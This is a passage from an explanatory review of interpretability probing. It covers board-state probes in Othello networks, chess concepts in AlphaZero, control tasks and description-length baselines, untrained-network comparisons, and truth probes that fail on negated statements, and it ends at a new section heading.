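The error rates fit this explanation. The table gives the best layer for each probe.

| Study | Probe | Labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
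| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

In hindsight, the relative labels "mine" and "yours" suit the task, because both players follow the same rule and a network that uses these labels can learn each pattern of legal moves once instead of once per colour. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (units of the attention mechanism) that attended only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even positions in the move list as the turn changed.

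Editing the activations also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer reduced errors from an average of 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

These edits don't establish which labelling is the network's own. On any single turn, changing a disc from black to white also switches it between "mine" and "yours", so the earlier edits by colour worked almost as well. The evidence for the relative labels is that a much simpler function can recover them. This supports Hänni's insistence on simple functions, since the nonlinear probe recovered the human concept almost perfectly from a network that apparently stored a different one.

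The linear black-and-white probe could also have misled researchers because its accuracy of 75% to 80% looks like a noisy reading of the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared that accuracy with that of a predictor that never sees the network's activations. For each square, this predictor uses only whether a player has placed a disc there, which player, and how long ago, and it ignores later captures. It was right about 80% of the time, while Garg's linear probe for colour was right 74% of the time. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, far more than disc placement alone can explain.

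Garg trained these probes on about 4,700 positions per square. Even the relative concept is only weakly natural if we judge naturalness, as Hänni does, by the number of labels a search needs, though nobody has established how few labels would be enough.

The original choice of colours was reasonable, because a person looking at a board sees black and white discs. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions" onto the network. They also doubt that there is always one right description. If a network that computes gravity has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects, we could call the neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

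The result is encouraging for the assumption behind probing, but it shows how much depends on the choice of concept. The network had a variable close to the one people were looking for, and a linear probe recovered it once the labels were right. The researchers could find those labels only because they could calculate both versions of the concept for every position.

### A board model or a collection of rules?

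An accurate probe for the board doesn't show how the network computes the board state, or whether it always uses it. Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network sometimes works without the full board state. From about move 30, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Late in the game, when most squares are full, a simple shortcut may be enough to find the legal moves. Edits to the board state still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network seems to use more than one method.

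*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a single neuron from earlier work. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is often right, because the move may have captured that line of discs. But A4 may be legal only because of a capture in another direction, in which case D4 could still be "mine". Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake.

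Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the board, the last move and the discs just flipped. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing these neurons with their trees left the network's predictions largely intact, but removing the neurons made the predictions much worse.

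They also switched off the neurons associated with one pattern that makes a given square legal, such as a particular diagonal. Outside the middle of the board, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern. When a different pattern made the square legal, this happened in 0.76% of positions. The neurons therefore matter for the patterns their trees describe, but the small percentages suggest the network has other ways to reach the same answer.

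A network can use local rules and still have a board model. In the account that Singh and colleagues accept, the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves, and it can do both with many local rules. *Agreement* between a probe and the network's board variable doesn't require the network to compute that variable by a general method. But local rules may fail on unusual positions in ways that a general method would not.

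In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that linear maps could closely align the models' final-layer activations, even when fitted without paired examples. This is some further evidence that the models represent the board, but it is limited because all seven learned to predict the same moves. The identifiability theorems already suggest that models with the same predictions can have matching final layers, whether or not they represent a board.

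*MetaOthello* (2026) tests the board variable more directly, in networks trained on more than one version of Othello's rules. Directions from a probe for the classic game edited the board in a variant called DelFlank about as well as DelFlank's own directions did, although the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. This suggests the network uses much the same board variable under both sets of rules.

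The strongest objection comes from a test of how networks learn new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) assigned each possible board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned networks on a small number of labelled games. If a network represents games by their board positions, it should give the same answer for two games that end in the same position, and often different answers for games that end in different ones. They scored both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect.

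A transformer already trained to predict legal Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same two measures. The earlier training therefore gave the first transformer no advantage on tasks that depend on the board.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards with the same legal next moves. When they fine-tuned a network called Mamba to output the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board matched those on the true one. These results don't rule out an accurate board variable, because fine-tuning may instead draw on other information in the activations, such as the order of the moves.

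Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, help reconcile the two sets of findings. At any point in a game, some squares affect which moves are legal next and others don't. Linear probes decoded the relevant squares more accurately than the others at every layer, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

To explain this, Rofin and colleagues divided the training signal into three parts. A network can learn a feature because it helps predict the next move, because later positions use it through attention to predict later moves, or because the network learns it at one position and also computes it at others, since all positions share the same weights. For squares irrelevant to the next move, they could not distinguish the first effect from zero, but the other two were positive. The network therefore learns the whole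 board, but represents those squares less reliably.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) shows that linear probes can also separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make. Although the network can represent the rules well, it follows them imperfectly. The total probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game, to 7.1% at move 58.

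The evidence suggests that the network has a real but incomplete model of the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly concludes that a world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour, while rough rules explain the rest. A probe for the board is therefore reliable for some squares and stages of the game but less reliable for others, and its average accuracy does not show this difference.

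### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It plays better than any person when it combines its network with a search through possible moves. If its network contains human chess concepts, it can't have learned them by imitating people.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) took most of their concepts from the formulas that conventional chess programs use to evaluate positions. These ranged from simple concepts, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), to mobility and the overall evaluation of a position. The probes were linear and sparse, so each used only some of the activations. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept at each block of layers and at many points during AlphaZero's training, which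 showed when and where each concept became readable.

Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activations than from its input, so the network had partly computed them. Many also became readable at about the same time early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to use human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the most important concept was material, the total worth of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only much later. This suggests a connection between the concepts and AlphaZero's judgement, but McGrath and colleagues stress that their methods measure correlation, not causation.

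The probes usually recovered the concepts incompletely. The positions with the largest errors had features in common, so the errors weren't just random noise. AlphaZero may have its own version of a concept, which differs from the human one in those positions, or it may represent the human version in a form that a linear probe can't fully read. This is hard to settle in chess, because a program's formula for king safety is only one way to define it. Othello doesn't have this problem, since there is no doubt about who owns a disc.

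A fixed list of human concepts also can't reveal concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) therefore describes a search for concepts that doesn't use human labels. The researchers kept the concepts that they could teach to another AI system and that differed from what they found in human games. They then turned these concepts into puzzles for four leading grandmasters to study.

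### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

Hänni's proposal to look for energy and momentum in a physics model assumes that a network that predicts motion well has learned something like physics. Vafa and colleagues tested a related assumption with simulated solar systems. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets from their earlier positions at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance, and it could continue orbits accurately for a long time.

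Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force and then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They repeated the search on five sets of solar systems and got a different, nonsensical formula each time. One of them made the force depend only on cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law in every case.

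They also fine-tuned the network on 100 small artificial datasets whose answers were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on separate rules of thumb for each task, much as Kepler could predict the planets' paths without Newton's explanation.

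The force test is somewhat unfair to the network. A planet's own mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its path, because a heavier planet needs proportionally more force for the same acceleration. The network's inputs therefore contained little information about one of the masses in the formula, whereas the comparison model received that mass directly. This can't fully explain the result, however, because the network could compute the distance to the sun from the positions it received, yet distance appeared in only two of the five formulas.

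Failure after fine-tuning also doesn't prove that a probe would find nothing, because the network may contain a readable variable that fine-tuning doesn't pick up. But the study undermines the argument that a network that predicts well must have the standard concepts of its field.

### A geometry predicted in advance

In most probing studies, researchers choose a concept because it matters to people. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead used theory to derive what a good predictor should represent, then looked for it.

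They generated text from simple processes with hidden states. One process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, and its hidden state is the current place in this cycle. An ideal observer who knows the process but not the current place has to infer it from the digits. This observer's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. If η is the belief and x is the next token, the updated belief is

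η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of producing x while moving from one state to another, and 1 is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the repeating process, the observer starts by giving each place a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random digit, so the next digit is random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If that digit is 0, the one after it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The observer now gives 0 and 1 equal chances, as at the start, but has a different belief about the current place and so assigns different probabilities to later digits.

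Shai and colleagues first used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. Each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, and theory predicts that the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer on the output of this process and used linear regression to map the transformer's 64 activations to the ideal beliefs. The fractal appeared in the result, even when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and examined the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so it couldn't produce the fractal from arbitrary labels.

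For Mess3, however, beliefs and next-token predictions have much the same geometry, so the network might have represented only the predictions. The team's second process produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 possible beliefs imply the same next-token prediction, which makes it possible to test whether the network represents more than the predictions. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network matched distances between the ideal beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and distances between the next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). This comparison somewhat favours the ideal beliefs, because the regression was fitted to them.

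In this case, the full set of beliefs could be read from all the layers combined, but not from the final layer alone. The theory allows for this, because the final layer needs only the information that affects the next token.

These results are strong evidence of *decodability* for a concept that nobody chose by looking at the network. They also support *agreement*, since the beliefs became easier to read as the network's predictions improved. They are weaker evidence of *use*, because Shai and colleagues did not edit the beliefs to see whether the predictions changed. Cao and colleagues mention later work in which such networks form their beliefs through attention layers that add a small correction for each earlier token.

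### From small worlds to language models

Small models can show that something is possible. The Othello work shows that a network trained only on sequences can learn a variable for a hidden state, and that a linear probe can miss this variable if the probe's definition differs slightly from the network's. Larger models don't make that mistake less likely. The orbital study gives one clear case of a model that predicted extremely well without learning the expected concepts.

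Experiments on game models can't show how often either outcome occurs in language models. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible values each, and the moves determine all of them. There is no comparable list of variables for the world behind ordinary text, and people disagree about many of its facts. The result that different learners must share a natural latent doesn't help much even in Othello, because neither half of a game's moves determines the final board.

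The training data may matter as well. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games from real competitions, whose players were trying to win. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probes misread 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. Cao and colleagues describe a network trained on competition games that accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Human text resembles competition games more than random ones, because people write only a small part of what they could write. But the competition dataset was more than a hundred times smaller than the random one, so its size may explain the difference.

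Some of the analysis carries over to language. Rofin and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories while blocking the signal that rewards features for being useful later in the text. This made the models much worse at predicting words, but probes could still read parts of speech and other grammatical features about as well. Grammar seems to be useful immediately, like the Othello squares that affect the next move, so a probe for it may be more dependable than one for a property that matters only later.

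Probing for truth could run into the same problem as probing for the colour of a disc. To predict what someone will write next, a language model may need to track what that writer believes is true, just as the Othello network tracks discs relative to the player. What the writer believes matches what is true whenever the writer is right, so the two are hard to tell apart. Researchers could relabel every Othello disc because they knew whose turn it was, but to relabel statements in the same way, they would have to know what each writer believed.

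## Comparisons with random labels, untrained networks and other explanations of a probe's accuracy

Researchers could compute competing sets of labels for every disc on an Othello board and see which set fitted the network best. They can't do this for most concepts, so they ask instead how well a probe would score if the network had contributed nothing. Garg's predictor, which never saw the Othello network's activations, was one such comparison. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes a probe for moral content that has to beat a classifier based only on word counts by at least 10 percentage points. Other comparisons change the labels or the network itself.

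### Random labels for words

Most words usually have the same part of speech from one sentence to the next. Even if the network has computed nothing about grammar, a probe that can tell which word an activation vector belongs to can therefore learn that "walk" is a verb (an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how accurate a probe can be by memorising words in this way.

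Hewitt and Liang created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as a preposition in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to learn them word by word, but what it memorises still works on new sentences that contain the same words. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on the real and the random labels, and called the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity.

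Their second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as "dog" depends on "barked" in "The dog barked". The control task replaced grammar with a rule picked at random for each word: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
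|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear (a simple probe for pairs of words) | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, replacing the linear probe with the large nonlinear one raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones. The large probe had far more capacity than the real task needed, and its tiny advantage on that task may come from the extra capacity. It also often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself was combining separate cues for "plural" and "name". But even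 the linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right, so a linear probe can also memorise a great deal.

The results for dependencies are harder to interpret. The nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate on the random rule than on real grammar, but it was also 3.3 points more accurate than the simpler probe on real grammar. ELMo may therefore represent some grammatical structure in a form that the simpler probe can't decode. Low selectivity doesn't show whether a probe's accuracy comes from structure the network already represents or from the probe learning the task itself.

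Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. In ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's accuracy on random labels was only 65.2%, apparently because word identity is harder to read there. Its accuracy on real labels was 96.6%, slightly lower than in the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there, not because that layer represents grammar better. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one.

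Hewitt and Liang's test depends on fixing one random label per word. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe with an attention mechanism predicted the final answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from its activations with 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for a linear probe. The same attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, which the paper takes as evidence that the probe reads out information rather than working out the answers itself. But a probe trained on random answers should fail to predict the real ones whichever of these it does. Training the probe on an untrained network's activations would have been a more informative test.

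### Description length

A probe's accuracy does not show how much effort was needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in the shortest possible message. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. But Bob does not have the trained probe at the start, so the message length also has to include the bits needed to convey it.

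In one version, called the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's probabilities to send the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger batches. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(batch i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i batches. If the probe learns the concept from a few examples, nearly all the later labels are cheap. Another version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

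Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large nonlinear probe. Sending all 950,000 labels without using the activations would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Online code, real labels | Online code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
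| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

For the word vectors, which ignore context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels. This can happen because a word completely determines its random label but not always its part of speech, as "love" can be a noun or a verb. But the probe needed many more examples to learn the random labels, so their code was longer. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors, and accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

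The online code comes close to measuring naturalness in Hänni's sense, but it shows how quickly a probe learns people's labels, not whether the probe has found the model's own version of the concept.

### Can a network add information?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. Let S be a sentence, R the activations that a network computes from it, and T a property such as a word's part of speech. Write I(T; S) for the information that the sentence gives about the property, in bits. Processing can lose information but never create it, so

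I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, we could in principle recover the sentence S from its activations R. The same rule then also gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), so the two amounts are equal. A perfect probe would find exactly as much information about grammar in BERT's activations as in the original text, so we would learn something about language from it but nothing about BERT.

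On this view, reading a concept from the activations is no different from learning the task, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language. They prefer to measure how much more information a probe extracts from a network's activations than from fixed word vectors. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word. A probe reduced this to about 0.39 bits using the word vectors and 0.23 bits using the activations of a multilingual BERT, so context added 0.16 bits of information. BERT improved on the word vectors in only five of eleven languages for parts of speech, but in all eleven for grammatical dependencies, where the gain was at most about 12% of the initial uncertainty.

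This measure and selectivity differ less than the arguments for them do. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that they have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy instead of accuracy.

The best reply to the objection is that ease of extraction matters. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but most readers can't use it. A network's later layers also have limited computation, so they can use a concept more easily if it is available along one direction than if extracting it takes a long calculation. Hänni requires features to be simple functions of the activations for much the same reason.

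For example, in six languages, Pimentel and colleagues' probes extracted slightly less about parts of speech from BERT than from the word vectors. Perfect probes would extract at least as much from BERT, because its activations also determine the word, but the real probes had limited training data and could not recover everything. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is a reasonable target and call for a rigorous definition of it. Description length is one candidate, although what is easy for a particular probe may not be easy for the network's next layer.

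### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations can still contain most of what was in its input. A random square matrix almost always has an inverse, so multiplying by it loses no information. A probe can easily tell words apart even if their vectors are random, because each word keeps the same vector and random vectors with hundreds of coordinates are nearly perpendicular. Random layers that mix neighbouring positions also give the probe some context.

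This makes untrained networks a demanding baseline. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but used untrained layers above them. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on this network, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Voita and Titov made a similar comparison on a larger dataset. The online code was 462 kilobits for the word vectors alone, 294 for a random first layer and 192 for the trained one. More than half of the first layer's improvement over the word vectors therefore came from mixing in neighbouring words, which needs no training.

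*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a demonstration from 2009, in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social situations in a dead fish. The test trains the same probe on B randomised networks and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised networks on any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only on the middle layers.

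A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The probes explained about 45% of the variance when applied directly to the model's word vectors, and about 38% after randomised layers had processed those vectors. Probes did better on the outputs of the trained layers than on those of the randomised ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layer.

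The test measures what training has added, so a layer can fail it and still contain the information. Much of the information about parts of speech, for instance, was already in the word vectors. Word vectors can also be a product of training. Pythia learned its own, including the geography in them, but in this test that geography is counted as part of the baseline.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a related problem with sparse autoencoders, which learn features without labelled data. A language model describes each feature from examples of text that activate it, and a score measures how well the description identifies other such examples. Across Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, these scores were often similar for trained and randomised networks. They fell to about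 chance when a word's vector changed randomly each time the word appeared.

This result concerns sparse autoencoders and doesn't show that supervised probes fail in the same way, but it probably has a similar cause. Features from the randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained networks, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. This difference appeared in a direct measurement but not in the average score.

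### Probes trained on false positives

A probe may also rely on something that the network has learned but that merely accompanies the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied this in *Probing the Probes*, using ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. They trained linear probes for each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, using 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it. Because the activations had so many coordinates, every probe separated its training photographs perfectly, and only its accuracy on new photographs was informative.

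For horses, they first trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 photographs without horses that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other photographs without horses, so none of its training photographs contained a horse. Across all the objects, probes trained this way detected the real object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The cosine between the directions of an object's two probes averaged 0.62, while the cosine between probes for sinks and toilets was 0.44.

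Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations, such as the pasture around a horse. An image they generated to activate the ordinary car probe as strongly as possible seemed to contain vegetation and stretches of road. The vegetation and road became much less prominent when they removed the part of the probe's direction that it shared with the second probe.

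The 74% accuracy shows that a probe can score well without any examples of its concept. The cosine is weaker evidence, because the second probe's training examples were selected using the first probe, so some similarity was inevitable. The false positives may also include photographs that ResNet50 itself represents as horse-like, such as pictures of cows. The second probe could then have learned partly from the network's errors, which a faithful probe should reproduce.

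They propose three kinds of measure to supplement accuracy:

- Hard accuracy is accuracy on photographs whose backgrounds have been swapped for random ones without the object.
- The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from the part of the photograph showing the object.
- Robustness is the average of 1 − |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖, where v is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and Δz is the change in activations when, for example, someone flips the photograph or replaces its background.

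The table compares ordinary probes with probes trained on object outlines to mark each object's location. The last column gives results for outline probes that were also restricted to using the same weights everywhere in the picture.

| Measure | Ordinary probe | Outline probe | Outline probe, same weights everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.9% | 63.3% | 72.8% |
| Hard accuracy | 55.1% | 59.0% | 60.7% |
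| Segmentation score | 0.161 | 0.231 | 0.225 |
| Robustness to new backgrounds | 0.938 | 0.990 | 0.993 |

The fall from 82.9% to 55.1% is the most striking result, since guessing would give 50%. The robustness scores are less informative because a meaningless probe would also score close to 1. In a space with many dimensions, almost any random direction is nearly perpendicular to a given change.

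These measures test whether a probe matches the human concept, not whether it matches the network's own variable. If ResNet50's variable for horses responds to pasture, a faithful probe should too, and it will do badly when the pasture is removed. Pasted backgrounds may also disrupt the network's processing. The results are strong evidence that the probes don't isolate the objects people had in mind, but weaker evidence that they miss the network's own variables.

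Probes on language models can have the same problem. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language learners' proficiency seemed to rely on a text's language and topic. The probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on familiar kinds of data but by only 0.043 on unfamiliar kinds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Looking inside a labelled direction

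When researchers find a direction without labels, they have to examine it to work out what it means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that directions found with labels rarely get this scrutiny. If a direction was trained on photographs labelled "horse", it is easy to assume that it represents horses.

One way to check a probe is to break it down into features that already have descriptions. In an informal experiment on Gemma 2, the probe was a weighted sum of features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations. It learned from 64 pairs of sentences that contrasted AI and computers with people and older technology, and it classified held-out sentences with 88.5% accuracy. A penalty on the weights left only 82 of about 16,000 features in use.

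The feature with the largest weight was described as references to innovation and technology, while the one for artificial intelligence ranked twelfth. Features for relationships, emotions and fortune cookies had negative weights. The probe therefore seems to have learned a contrast between technical and human subjects, which reflects how the pairs were written. With so few sentences, a different set of features might have fitted equally well. The feature descriptions may also be misleading, and the results of Heap and colleagues are a reason not to trust them just because their average score is good.

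A probe could pass the tests with random labels and untrained networks and still track the wrong concept. For example, a probe meant to detect truth could instead learn to detect what the writer believes, and still have high selectivity, a short code and much higher accuracy than a probe on an untrained network. Passing the tests does make it unlikely that the probe's accuracy comes only from memorised words or from structure that random weights preserve, which strengthens the case for decodability.

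These comparisons also don't show that the model uses the information a probe finds, which may be left over from earlier processing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends control tasks and the simplest adequate probe, but treats even a successful result as evidence only that the information is present.

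## Do supervised probes keep working on new kinds of input?

A probe that reads a model's own version of a concept should keep working wherever the concept applies, while one that reads something merely correlated with the concept in the training data should fail on inputs where that correlation doesn't hold. Unlike comparisons with random labels and untrained networks, tests on new kinds of input can therefore give evidence that a probe reads the model's own version of the concept.

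How well a probe works on new data is imperfect evidence of whether it reads one of the model's own variables. A probe that reads only a correlate sometimes works on new data too. Garg trained a classifier to guess a user's age group from the wording of conversations, without access to any activations. GPT-3.5 played the user in the training conversations. When Llama-2 played the user instead, the classifier was still right 88% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe that does read one of the model's own variables can still fail on new data, because the model may have several local versions of the concept, perhaps one for geography and another for arithmetic.

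Most of the evidence concerns truth, which researchers have tested on many kinds of statement.

### Why negation breaks a truth probe

In the best-known failure, Levinstein and Herrmann found that a published truth probe stopped working on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that the probe had learned something merely correlated with truth, and tested their own probes on statements unlike the training data. Garg later compared Marks and Tegmark's results with those of classifiers trained only on the wording of the same training statements.

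| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, Llama-2 13B | Probe, Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities, without "not" | The same cities, with "not" | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

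The first two results are impressive because comparing numbers has little in common with translating Spanish. The last two show how a probe can go wrong when its training data contain only one form of statement. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements could learn the rule "the first number is greater", which is right about all of them but wrong about every "smaller than" statement. Training on both forms rules out that rule.

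In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the negation failure with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, their account amounts to

a = τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P,

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P a direction that depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement contains "not". The product τp is +1 whenever the statement would be true without the "not". For "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated, it is (−1) · (−1) = +1. The second direction therefore tracks whether Paris and France belong together.

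Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ along t_G + t_P, so this is the direction that a difference-of-means probe learns. Among negated statements, they differ along t_G − t_P. The gap that the probe sees between true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe still works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, but if t_P is longer, it classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

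Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. They studied four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer they trained a linear probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

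From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated ones, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, but performance recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger's group had studied, each explained about 33%, and after that t_G explained more. Explained variance grows with the square of a direction's length, so the formula predicts a reversal at around layer 12, which fits the recovery. Poulis and colleagues conclude that Bürger's two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth.

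They say the early probes detect a surface feature. This seems slightly unfair, because the word "not" doesn't reveal whether Paris is in France. The early layers apparently retrieve whether the city and country match, and later layers combine this with the negation. In Othello, disc colour and disc owner also differ only by a factor of +1 or −1. In both cases the probe found something close to the intended concept, and its high score on familiar data didn't reveal the difference.

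### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

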